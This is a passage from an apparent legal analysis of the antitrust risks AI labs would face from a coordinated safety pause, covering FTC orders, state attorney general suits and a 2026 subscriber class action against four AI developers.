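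The order also bars Dentsu, even when acting alone, from relying on lists that sort publishers by political viewpoint unless a client expressly asks for one. A similar order against an AI lab might forbid it to apply a capability threshold that it had worked out with its rivals, even if it no longer had an agreement with them. Dentsu may still make ordinary business decisions by itself, and a lab under such an order could still delay a model for its own reasons. But if the lab's order also lasted ten years, a long time in AI, the lab might have to ask the court to change it before joining a safety arrangement that a later government supported.

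The FTC cannot fine a company for a first unfair method of competition. It can seek civil penalties if the company breaks an administrative order. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counted as a separate violation. A lab that defied such an order for 180 days would owe at most about $9.6 million for a single continuing breach, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. Breaking a federal court order is riskier for the company because the judge can punish it as contempt. Dentsu agreed that the FTC would need to prove a breach only on the balance of probabilities.

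The Commission also can't obtain refunds for customers in a case like this. For decades it persuaded courts to order companies to give up their gains under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions only injunctions. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), where a payday lender challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. Another section of the Act allows refunds in some cases about unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, but not in cases about unfair methods of competition. Private parties can't sue under Section 5, so an invitation that every rival refused would not by itself lead to treble damages under federal law.

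An FTC case could still become expensive for the labs indirectly. If the Commission published a complaint that quoted the labs' internal messages, subscribers could use those quotations in their own complaint to meet the *Twombly* pleading standard.

### Ferguson's remarks and the 2026 inquiry

On 15 September, a few days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson commented on the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he spoke at Georgetown University, gave his remarks as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said that if companies ask for regulation and an exemption at once, "all of my alarm bells go off", and that he thought they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to Mondaq, he also said that asking for both "sure sounds like moat-digging".

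These remarks were about lobbying, which the labs have a right to do, and Ferguson did not threaten to sue anyone. But he is evidently skeptical of the labs' stated safety motive. He had said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious", and Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he cited the nearly weekly release of new models as evidence. A joint pause would remove that evidence. If labs agreed to one without government backing, the FTC or the Justice Department would probably make a formal demand for documents.

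On 30 September the FTC confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies. Every available account describes it as an inquiry into harm to consumers, not into the proposed slowdown. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior FTC official as saying that the agency planned to demand information and testimony from the labs and METR about possible dangers to consumers. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts, which fall under a different part of Section 5 from unfair methods of competition.

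The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Amodei's September essay therefore cannot have prompted it.

On 14 October the Commission sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and asks about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Her source said the focus was on possible violations of consumer protection law, and that outside AI organisations would receive demands later. Her report does not mention agreements or talks between labs.

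The inquiry could still turn up evidence for an antitrust case. If the FTC requests documents about safeguards, it might receive an email in which two labs discuss delaying a model, and its consumer protection staff could pass that email to their antitrust colleagues. The labs' lawyers should therefore read any messages between labs about safety before handing them over, and should assume that the FTC will also read them for antitrust evidence.

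The inquiry may also help the labs defend themselves. Curi writes that Ferguson, like other officials, has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. A lab that fears an FTC case over an unsafe model has its own reason to delay it. If several labs delay their models in the same months, each can say it did so because of that fear rather than an agreement. That explanation would fail if their messages showed that they had also agreed on the dates.

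## Suits by state attorneys general

Even if the Justice Department and the FTC both agreed not to act against a joint pause, a lab would still face more than fifty other potential enforcers. Every US state has an attorney general, usually elected, who can sue under federal antitrust law without federal approval. Nearly every state also has its own antitrust statute. Felstead counts these officials among the reasons a lab's general counsel might advise against a pause, because a federal decision not to sue does not bind them.

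### How a state can sue

The best-known route is the parens patriae suit. Under a 1976 amendment to the Clayton Act, an attorney general can sue in federal court to recover what residents lost through a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Residents don't have to join the suit, and those who prefer to sue for themselves can opt out. The judge must exclude any loss for which a court has already awarded damages, for example in a subscribers' class action. A state that wins receives treble damages and its legal costs.

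The amendment covers only natural persons, so a state can't use it to recover businesses' losses, and businesses buy a large share of what the labs sell. It also generally covers only residents who bought directly from a defendant. If the defendants agreed to fix prices, the state can prove the total loss by statistics or sampling, without examining each purchase. The labs would argue that the state can't use this method against a pause, because a pause delays a product and doesn't necessarily affect its price.

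A state can also seek an injunction to protect its residents and its economy. In *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1945), the Supreme Court let Georgia sue railways over freight rates that allegedly held back the state's industry. The attorney general has to show only a threat of harm, so she could sue on the day the labs announced a pause and ask for a preliminary injunction. An injunction would be more useful than damages against a six-month pause, because damages might take five years to collect.

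A state that buys from the labs can also sue as a customer. In *Georgia v. Evans* (1942), the Supreme Court held that Georgia, like any other buyer, could claim treble damages from companies it accused of fixing the price of asphalt it had bought. State agencies and universities now buy AI models. In 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for a version of ChatGPT for its students and staff. The university would have as much trouble as the federal government proving how much the delay had cost it.

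The remaining route is the state's own antitrust law. The three largest states that might use one differ a good deal.

| | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Cartwright Act | Donnelly Act | Free Enterprise and Antitrust Act |
| Damages | Treble | Treble | Actual loss; treble if the violation was wilful or flagrant |
| Can customers who bought through an intermediary recover? | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
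| Civil penalty for a company | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $30 million for the largest companies |
| Criminal fine for a company | Up to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss | Up to $1 million | Up to $5,000 |
| Prison for individuals | Up to three years | Up to four years | Up to three years |

The attorneys general of California and New York can prosecute antitrust crimes themselves. In Texas, local prosecutors bring the charges and the attorney general can only assist them. State prosecutors seldom bring criminal antitrust charges except for plain bid rigging or price fixing, and they would have the same trouble convincing a jury to convict over a published pause as the Justice Department would.

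Civil penalties deserve more attention from the labs, because a state can collect them without proving that anyone lost money, which may be the hardest thing to prove in a pause case. The sums in the table are small for companies with billions in revenue. But California's attorney general can also use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation and lets judges count violations per customer. For a lab with two million Californian subscribers (an invented figure), the theoretical maximum is $5 billion. No judge is likely to impose anything close to that for an open safety measure, but the threat would strengthen the state's bargaining position in settlement talks.

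California has also made it easier to plead a conspiracy. Since January 2026, a complaint under the Cartwright Act has not had to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, though it must make an agreement plausible. Federal judges would still apply *Twombly*, but the attorney general can sue in state court, and *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014) leaves defendants little chance of moving such a suit to federal court. Proof of an agreement is the weakest part of the subscribers' case, so a complaint based on the same public statements might survive dismissal more easily in state court than in federal court.

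States that sue under federal law can also stay in the court they chose. Since 2022, a federal statute has exempted their antitrust suits from the procedure that lets a judicial panel send similar cases to one judge. Labs could therefore have to defend a single pause in California, New York and Texas at the same time.

### What the smog suits could not recover

States and others have sought compensation before over a technology that rivals allegedly held back. After the Justice Department settled with the carmakers in 1969, states, cities and farmers filed their own suits, and a judicial panel sent the cases to a federal judge in Los Angeles. Much of the compensation they sought was for the smog itself.

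The smog suits largely failed. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the Ninth Circuit held that neither the governments nor the farmers whose crops the smog had damaged could claim treble damages for the effects of dirty air. The alleged conspiracy had restrained competition in pollution-control equipment, which the farmers neither bought nor sold, though they plainly suffered from its absence. The court also followed *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972), in which the Supreme Court had refused to let a state claim damages for harm to its general economy.

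The Ninth Circuit let the claims for an injunction continue, but those failed too. The claimants wanted the carmakers to fit controls to older cars already on the road. In 1976 the court upheld the dismissal of this request because such an order would clean the air without restoring competition. AMF, a manufacturer that had tried to sell the carmakers its own device, lost in 1979 because it had sued too late.

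Congress passed the parens patriae amendment in 1976, partly in response to rulings like *Hawaii*. The amendment made residents' damages easier to claim but did not overturn the 1973 ruling's reasoning about who suffers an antitrust injury. A state could therefore claim for residents who paid for ChatGPT or Claude during a pause. It could hardly claim for the largest harms a pause might cause, which are the state's missed economic growth and the loss to patients who would have benefited from drugs the delayed model might have helped discover. A court would also be unlikely to order the labs to make up for lost time, for example by giving researchers free computing power.

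### Why a federal decision does not bind the states

A state can sue even after a federal agency has settled, because states and federal agencies have separate rights to sue and a settlement binds only those who sign it. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), California sued the day after the FTC approved a merger of supermarket chains on certain conditions. The Supreme Court held that a state could obtain even the break-up of the merged company. A state can also sue under its own antitrust statute, since the Court held in *California v. ARC America* (1989) that federal antitrust law does not displace state law.

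The Live Nation case shows that states can continue an antitrust suit after the Justice Department settles. The Department and 39 state attorneys general sued the concert promoter and its subsidiary Ticketmaster in 2024 for monopolising parts of the live music business. In March 2026, about a week into the trial, the Department settled, which surprised even the judge, according to Scannell's *Jury finds Live Nation and Ticketmaster operated as a monopoly* (2026). A handful of states joined the settlement, but the other 33 and Washington, DC, carried on with Jeffrey Kessler, a private antitrust lawyer, as their lead counsel. They included California, New York and Texas, according to TheWrap's *Live Nation Found Liable for Monopoly Practices by Federal Jury*.

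On 15 April the jury found for the states on every federal and state claim (Wilson, Haney and Burdette, 2026, *Live Nation Shows States, Experts Key To Antitrust Verdicts*). It found an overcharge of $1.72 a ticket in 22 states. Live Nation estimated the total at less than $150 million before trebling. A law professor told NPR that the money would probably go to the states, not to concertgoers (*A jury declared Live Nation a monopoly*, 2026). Semafor reported that Omeed Assefi of the Antitrust Division, though proud of the division's settlement, called the verdict "a great and historic outcome".

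The verdict isn't final. As of late November, the judge had not ruled on Live Nation's requests to overturn it or on whether to approve the federal settlement (Houghton 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). The states plan to ask him in February 2027 to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation. The Justice Department argues that the settlement is faster than any remedy the states could win (Law360, *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*).

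Houghton reports that Live Nation disclosed in October that its chief executive had spoken to President Trump by phone in February, before the settlement. The states now cite such contacts as a reason for the judge to reject the deal. If labs won White House support for a pause, the states could take as much interest in how they won it as in the pause itself.

Live Nation also makes the states look somewhat more capable than they are. The Justice Department had investigated the company and helped bring the case to trial before it left, so the states took over a nearly finished case. If the Department closed a case against the labs early, the states would have to gather most of the evidence themselves. They can demand documents before suing, as federal agencies can, and the Department must share its investigative files on request as far as the law allows. But few attorneys general have enough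 staff to litigate against Google on their own.

### Texas v. BlackRock

The closest recent model for a suit over a pause is an antitrust case about coal. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers. Two more states joined in January 2025. All thirteen had Republican attorneys general. The states sued both for themselves and as parens patriae (on behalf of their residents), under the Clayton Act, Section 1 of the Sherman Act and nine states' antitrust laws.

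The three asset managers don't mine coal themselves, but together they held between about 25% and 34% of seven listed coal producers and smaller stakes in two others, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). The states allege that the asset managers joined climate initiatives, publicly committed to cutting emissions, and then used their votes and meetings with management to press the producers to mine less. Between 2019 and 2022, the producers' output fell by 18–19% and average prices rose by 21–25%. In one of the two markets, privately owned coal companies, in which the asset managers held no shares, raised their output over the same period.

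Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case go ahead on 1 August 2025. He opened his ruling with the principle that antitrust law "does not yield to the prevailing social policy of the day". On the Section 1 claim, he had to decide whether the states had alleged an agreement or only that three investors held similar views. He thought it suggestive that BlackRock and Vanguard had joined one of the initiatives on the same day and that State Street had followed within weeks. He listed the defendants' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" among the plus factors.

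The labs see their belief that AI is dangerous as a justification, or at least as a sign of good faith. Under Kernodle's reasoning, sharing that belief is also evidence that they agreed. The Ninth Circuit treats a common motive as weak evidence, and it is somewhat odd to infer a conspiracy from a shared moral belief. But a state can choose where to sue, and a Texas court would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

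Kernodle was ruling on the complaint alone, so he had to assume that the states' allegations were true. He accepted that the states might be unable to prove them (OK Energy Today, *BlackRock loses bid to have ESG lawsuits by Oklahoma Texas*, 2025).

The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states with a joint statement of interest, a brief in which the government gives its view of the law in someone else's case. Kernodle let their lawyers speak at the hearing and quoted the statement in explaining how large a shareholding must be to influence a company. The agencies thus helped establish a theory about collective climate commitments without having to prove a case themselves. They could do the same if a state sued over a pause, which would suit an administration that disliked the pause but doubted it could win its own case.

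Vanguard settled in February 2026. It paid $29.5 million and admitted no violation, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It promised not to use its shares to direct companies' business strategies, and not to pressure companies by threatening to sell those shares. It also agreed to give the states documents and witnesses for their case against the other two defendants. The payment is trivial for a company of Vanguard's size, but the promise to cooperate matters because the first defendant to settle becomes a source of evidence against the others. In a suit over a pause, the lab that had been least keen on pausing would probably settle first.

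BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the suit, arguing in May that the chain from their investments to household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", according to *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit* (Perera, 2026). In a ruling reported on 2 November, Kernodle narrowed the case but kept the claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought for their residents who buy electricity, according to *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026). BlackRock has also demanded documents from Texas's own utility regulator, which is resisting, according to *Texas Utility Commission Looks To Quash Coal Subpoena* (Perlman, 2026). A state that sued over a pause would likewise have to expect questions about what its own agencies had said on AI safety.

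Labs that signed a joint pause would be easier to sue than the asset managers in two respects. The labs would be limiting their own output, so a state would not need to show that shareholders had influenced it. They also sell subscriptions directly to the state's residents, with no intervening markets.

The coal case is stronger in other respects. The asset managers had joined initiatives with written commitments, whereas the four AI companies' September statements contain no limit that anyone accepted. The states could also point to three years of falling coal output and rising prices. But an AI lab's subscribers might pay the same price throughout a pause, and the state would have to compare the model they used with one the lab never finished.

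### The truck makers' promise to California

Nebraska brought a smaller case without other states. In 2023 the main American truck manufacturers signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California's air regulator and promised to follow its emissions rules for heavy vehicles. According to Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, they agreed to comply even if a court overturned the rules. In November 2024 he and two fuel-industry groups sued four of the manufacturers and their trade association in a county court under Nebraska's antitrust law. His office's *Attorney General Hilgers Sues Truck Manufacturers* called the arrangement "a classic antitrust violation" that would raise prices and reduce output. Hilgers wanted the court to declare the partnership void nationwide, according to Overdrive's *Nebraska AG sues truck manufacturers over Clean Truck Partnership with CARB*.

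The case ended before a judge decided whether Nebraska's attorney general was right. In June 2025 Congress and the president revoked the federal permission that California's main truck rules depended on. Two months later the parties ended the case and agreed, in the *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2025), that the partnership was void and unenforceable. The manufacturers admitted nothing, paid nothing and denied that the partnership had ever affected supply or prices. They argued that they had followed California's rules because those rules were the law. Labs would have the same defence under a compulsory pause.

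The case shows the risk in an arrangement that might appeal to the labs if Congress does nothing, in which each lab promises a sympathetic state to observe its limits on training. Promising to obey a valid law is safe, but promising to keep to the limits even if a court strikes them down starts to look like a private agreement despite the state's involvement, particularly if each lab signs because the others are signing. Withdrawing is also risky. California's air regulator sued the truck makers in October 2025 for leaving the partnership that another state sued them for joining.

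### The attorneys general's letter

Many states would find it awkward to sue over a pause, because their attorneys general have asked for AI to slow down. On 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's essay, a coalition led by Letitia James of New York wrote to the leaders of Congress to call for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols", federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI's advance. The coalition cited Amodei's appeal, according to ABC Color's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA* (2026).

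The published lists name 24 states that signed the letter, along with Washington, DC, and American Samoa, though the headline of ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives 23. Eleven are in the East (Connecticut, Delaware, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, Rhode Island, Vermont and Virginia), eight in the West (Arizona, California, Colorado, Hawaii, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington) and four in the Midwest (Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin). The other is Oklahoma, the only state that both signed the letter and sued the asset managers. Texas and Nebraska are not on the lists.

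The signatories asked governments to set the pace of AI development and did not endorse a private agreement among labs. They reminded Congress that they were already working to hold the labs accountable under state law. They also asked it not to override state laws, according to Steele (2026), in *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*. That request could matter to labs hoping for an antitrust exemption, because if Congress exempted a pause only from federal antitrust law, state statutes such as the Cartwright Act might still apply.

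Some state legislators have gone further than the attorneys general. In Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Legislators can't stop an attorney general from suing, but a lab's lawyers would quote them in its defense.

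No state is known to have opened an inquiry into the slowdown itself. In June, before the September essay, a group of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, according to Moon's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (2026). New York is investigating OpenAI over possible risks to consumers, and California is examining the Hugging Face incident, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). These inquiries are about too little caution, but like the FTC's, they could turn up messages between labs.

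### Which states might sue

The attorneys general most likely to sue are the Republicans who have already challenged collective commitments to a social goal. Six states (Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska, Texas and West Virginia) sued the asset managers and also joined the FTC's case against the advertising agencies. Their legal theory has survived a motion to dismiss, and they know how to work together on a case. If the president opposed a joint pause, they would also have a political reason to sue.

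The record of state attorneys general doesn't settle whether they would sue over a joint pause, because they may dislike AI companies for other reasons. West Virginia helped lead a bipartisan letter in which 42 attorneys general demanded better safeguards from AI companies. Inside Investigator's *Tong 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reported that Connecticut's William Tong, who joined the letter, accused the companies of being "in an arms race". An attorney general who signed such a letter can still sue the companies for pausing, but they would probably quote his own statements against him in court.

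Texas would have been the obvious leader under Ken Paxton, who brought the BlackRock case, but in November 2026 its voters elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, to replace him as attorney general (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). Within days of the election, the Justice Department moved to intervene in another of Paxton's suits, against Planned Parenthood (Nguyen 2026, *DOJ plans to take over Texas' Planned Parenthood lawsuit*). Johnson has promised more regulation of industry, and it is hard to predict whether he would regard a pause as overdue or as a cartel. Nebraska is now perhaps the likeliest state to sue first, since it took part in all three of the recent cases and brought one of them without any other state.

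The Democratic signatories of the September letter are unlikely to sue over a published pause with safety terms. Two of them, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, have already shown that they want labs to be able to stop. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, they obtained terms that let a safety committee halt the release of a model. The signatories would probably change their minds if subscription prices rose during the pause or smaller developers were shut out.

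A state suit is more likely than a federal one, if only because any one of more than fifty attorneys general could bring it. States generally have four years to claim damages, so future attorneys general could also sue. One elected in November 2030, for example, could still sue over a pause that ended in the summer of 2027.

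## Suits by subscribers: the September 2026 class action

Six days after Amodei's essay, and before any public authority had acted, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California. Their proposed class action tests whether customers can recover money when rival developers agree to improve their products more slowly.

### The case up to November 2026

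The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and are in Florida and California, according to Law360. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for any of these services. According to the Korea Times, they argue that a competitive market allows both responsibility and real progress. They say the main rivals harm consumers if they agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce".

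The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told Fortune that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-making companies control its safety. This position is shrewd because it lets his clients oppose the agreement without opposing caution. But it fits awkwardly with their claim that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not appear to claim that any company has raised its prices.

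If the subscribers win, the Clayton Act entitles them to treble damages and their legal costs. They could also ask for an injunction against the agreement.

The first dispute was over SpaceXAI, which asked the judge to separate it from the other defendants and tried to invoke arbitration. Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July (KQED, 2026). The subscribers opposed this request on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November.

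Federal rules let claimants sue several defendants together if the claims arise from the same events and raise a common question. A conspiracy claim usually meets this test easily, because the alleged agreement is the common event. Claims against companies that merely did the same thing are easier to separate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Nvidia Sway Judge to Split Authors’ AI Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that in June a judge of the same court split up a suit in which authors accused Anthropic, Google, xAI and three others of using the same library of pirated books.

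SpaceXAI therefore has to defend itself alongside the others, although there is less public evidence against it than against any of them. As of late November, the legal press had reported no ruling on whether any subscriber must arbitrate, whether the complaint states a valid claim, or whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Has any subscriber lost anything yet?

The complaint could fail even if the companies did agree to slow down. A federal court can hear a claim only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury or faces an imminent one. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Court held that they could not sue because the interception was not "certainly impending".

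Nobody has shown that an agreement delayed any of the four companies' models. On the day they sued, the subscribers had the same chatbots at the same prices as the week before. They could argue that their subscriptions lost value as soon as the companies agreed to slow down, because people subscribe partly in the expectation that the service will improve. Shares would lose value in that way, but subscribers can't resell their subscriptions, and many pay by the month. A customer who pays $20 for September gets the model on offer in September. If an upgrade due in January arrives in July, his loss begins in January, and by then he can cancel. A customer who paid for a year in advance has a better argument, because he paid partly for future models.

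A class action makes the problem worse. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but had sent businesses reports on only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the false reports, because the other 6,332 had faced a risk that never materialised. If two labs delayed models and two did not, customers of the labs that kept to their schedules might be in the same position as the 6,332.

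Under *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine* (1969), claimants who want only an injunction can show a significant threat of injury instead of actual injury, but the subscribers would still have to prove that there was an agreement for the court to forbid.

If Anthropic's postponement of pretraining eventually delays its next model, Claude subscribers could add the delay to their complaint, but they would have to show that the agreement caused it. A dismissal for lack of injury would not prevent them from suing again, because judges normally dismiss such cases without ruling on the merits.

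A signed pause would remove most of this difficulty for claimants. If four labs publicly promised to release nothing new for six months, their customers could point to an imminent delay on the first day. They would probably sue that week, since the four claimants in this case took only six days to sue and had no contract to rely on.

### The same price for a less improved product

A private claimant must also show antitrust injury, which is a loss that flows "from that which makes defendants' acts unlawful". The Supreme Court set this requirement in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, had taken over bowling alleys that could not pay for it. Other alleys complained that they would have earned more if Brunswick had let the failing ones close. The Court rejected their claim because they had lost money from increased competition. In *Atlantic Richfield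 v. USA Petroleum* (1990), the Court applied the same requirement to agreements that fall under the per se rule.

Subscribers are well placed to meet this requirement. If a joint pause is unlawful, it is because buyers get less than they would have under competition, and the subscribers are those buyers.

A loss other than a higher price can also count. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court named quality, service, safety and durability among the things that competition improves. A federal judge in San Jose applied this idea to a free service in *Klein v. Facebook* (2022). She let users proceed with a claim that more competition would have given them better privacy or some payment for their data.

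The closest precedent is *Glen Holly v. Tektronix* (2003), which binds the court in the September case. A company that rented out digital film-editing machines alleged that the manufacturer had agreed with its main rival to discontinue them. The trial judge found no antitrust injury, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because the agreement had deprived a customer of a competing product. A lab that agrees to hold back its next model deprives its customers of something similar. But the editing machines had already been on sale, so everyone knew what the customer had lost.

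A claim that customers paid the same price for a less improved product is therefore of a type that courts recognise. Proving it is much harder. A claimant in a price-fixing case can compare the prices during the cartel with those before and after. A subscriber has to compare the model he used with one that he never saw, and show several things about the missing model:

- The lab would have released it by a certain date if there had been no agreement.
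- It would have been available on his plan at the same price. A lab might have offered it only on a more expensive plan, or with a lower limit on use.
- It would have been better for him. New models sometimes do worse at particular tasks, and some customers dislike the change.
- Nothing else would have delayed it, such as a failed safety test or a shortage of chips.

The companies' conduct makes the last of these especially hard to prove. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, can point to the company's two pauses in training and argue that a dangerous model would have been released late anyway.

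Subscribers have an easier case to make when a company has promised them something. In a separate case, Claude subscribers claim that Anthropic misled them about how much use its more expensive plans allowed. A magistrate judge narrowed the case in November but let it continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Those subscribers can compare what they received with what the advertisements promised, while the antitrust claimants have to compare it with what competition would have produced, which no advertisement states. A lab that had advertised a new model for the spring and then joined a pause could face both kinds of claim.

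### A close enough connection

The subscribers must also have antitrust standing. In *Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983), unions accused a builders' association of pressing landowners and other builders to hire non-union firms. The Supreme Court thought the unions' losses too remote from that pressure. It considered how directly the violation had caused the harm, whether more direct victims could sue, how speculative the loss was, and whether damages might overlap or be too complicated to divide.

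Directness favors the subscribers, because they pay the companies they accuse and nobody is obviously better placed to complain about what a subscription contains. Overlap with other suits is also manageable, because a state suing on behalf of the same residents could not collect for the same loss twice, and business customers would be claiming for their own purchases.

The suit's main weakness is that the loss is speculative. Judges usually worry about this when the harm passes through a chain of other people's decisions, as it did in the carpenters' case. Here the chain is short, but the loss depends on a product that may never have existed. A judge could dismiss the case early on this ground, without deciding whether the companies had agreed to anything.

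### Subscribing through an app store

Under *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), only direct purchasers can recover damages for an overcharge under federal antitrust law. The state of Illinois and about 700 local authorities claimed they had paid too much for buildings because the makers of concrete blocks had fixed prices. Masonry contractors had bought the blocks, and general contractors had hired the masons. The Supreme Court did not want judges to trace an overcharge through each of these sales, so it left the claim to the first buyer.

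Someone who subscribes to Claude on Anthropic's website is plainly a direct purchaser, but someone who subscribes in an iPhone app may not be. In *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed iPhone owners to sue Apple over its commission on apps because they had bought the apps directly from Apple, even though the developers had set the prices. OpenAI could use that ruling against subscribers, because an iPhone owner who buys a ChatGPT subscription from Apple seems to be only an indirect purchaser from OpenAI. He would answer that Apple merely collects the payment and that OpenAI provides the service under its own contract with him. An Android user who pays through Google's store is probably safer, because Google is a defendant.

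Many subscribers could be affected. In *Bryant*, an earlier case in the same court, eleven ChatGPT customers sued Microsoft. Six reported paying $20 a month and five reported paying $19.99, probably because those five subscribed through an app store.

The rule does not apply to injunctions, and many states, including California, have rejected it for damages claims under their own laws. Florida's antitrust statute follows the federal rule, but courts there have allowed consumers to recover their actual losses under the state's unfair trade practices law. The September claimants come from California and Florida, so each could still seek damages under state law if a judge decides that an app store was the real seller.

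State law would be less useful for a nationwide class. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply California's consumer law to car buyers all over the country because the states' laws differed and each state had an interest in applying its own. Subscribers who need state law might therefore have to sue in separate groups.

### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator, and a class waiver stops the customer from bringing a claim as a group with others. Together they can end a consumer antitrust case, because few people would hire an economist to recover a few dollars. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a class waiver even though the merchants said that the expert evidence they needed would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The largest individual claim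 was worth about $38,500 after trebling.

The four developers have different rules for customer disputes. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI required American consumers to arbitrate individually unless they opted out within 30 days. Anthropic and Google sent disputes over Claude and Gemini to courts in California. Companies often revise such terms, and a lab planning a pause might be tempted to add a class waiver before pausing.

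A company can enforce its terms only against customers who accepted them, which may be a problem for SpaceXAI. In August 2026 another judge of the same court refused to move a privacy case against xAI to Texas, although Grok's terms required it. She found that neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave the user conspicuous enough notice to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). An arbitration clause in the same terms would presumably not have bound him either. But that decision covered only the screens one user saw. A paying subscriber also goes through a payment page, where the notice may be clearer, and a different judge need not follow the August ruling.

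An arbitration clause usually protects a lab only from its own customers. A ChatGPT subscriber has no contract with SpaceXAI about ChatGPT. Because members of a conspiracy are jointly and severally liable, the subscriber can claim the whole loss from SpaceXAI without suing OpenAI.

SpaceXAI could try to invoke OpenAI's arbitration clause, but the Ninth Circuit has made this difficult. In *Murphy v. DirecTV* (2013), the court refused to let the retailer Best Buy use the arbitration clause in DirecTV's customer agreement, even though the customers accused the two companies of acting together. If SpaceXAI won on arbitration, it would therefore avoid the claims of Grok subscribers but still face those of the other three companies' customers, unless they had also accepted its terms. The labs' lawyers would check whether any plaintiffs had accounts with more than one company.

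Since *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022), a company can lose its right to arbitrate by litigating first, even if the delay did the other side no harm. If OpenAI asks the judge to dismiss the case on its merits and loses, it may be too late to use its own arbitration clause.

Arbitration can also be expensive for the company. The company's terms usually require it to pay most of the fees, and claimants' lawyers can file thousands of individual cases at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees before any arbitrator heard a case. OpenAI tries to prevent this with terms that group similar claims into batches.

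### Can they sue as a class?

As an illustration, if ten million subscribers each lost $30, no lawyer would take the case for just one of them, but a class of all of them could claim $900 million after trebling. The companies would then have a strong reason to settle. The judge's decision on whether to certify a class may therefore matter more to both sides than the trial.

To certify a class for damages, a judge must find that questions common to all members matter more than individual ones. Whether there was an agreement is a common question, because the evidence is the same for every subscriber. Injury and loss are harder to treat as common questions.

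In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable television customers around Philadelphia claimed that Comcast had overcharged them, and offered four theories of how competition had weakened. The trial judge accepted only one of them for the class, but the customers' expert had calculated damages of about $875 million from all four together and could not separate them. The Supreme Court held that the calculation could not support a class because it did not measure the harm from the accepted theory alone.

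An expert for AI subscribers would have to separate the delay the agreement caused from the delay each lab would have chosen on its own. If OpenAI's next model came out five months late and its own safety problems accounted for two of those months, a calculation based on all five would fail.

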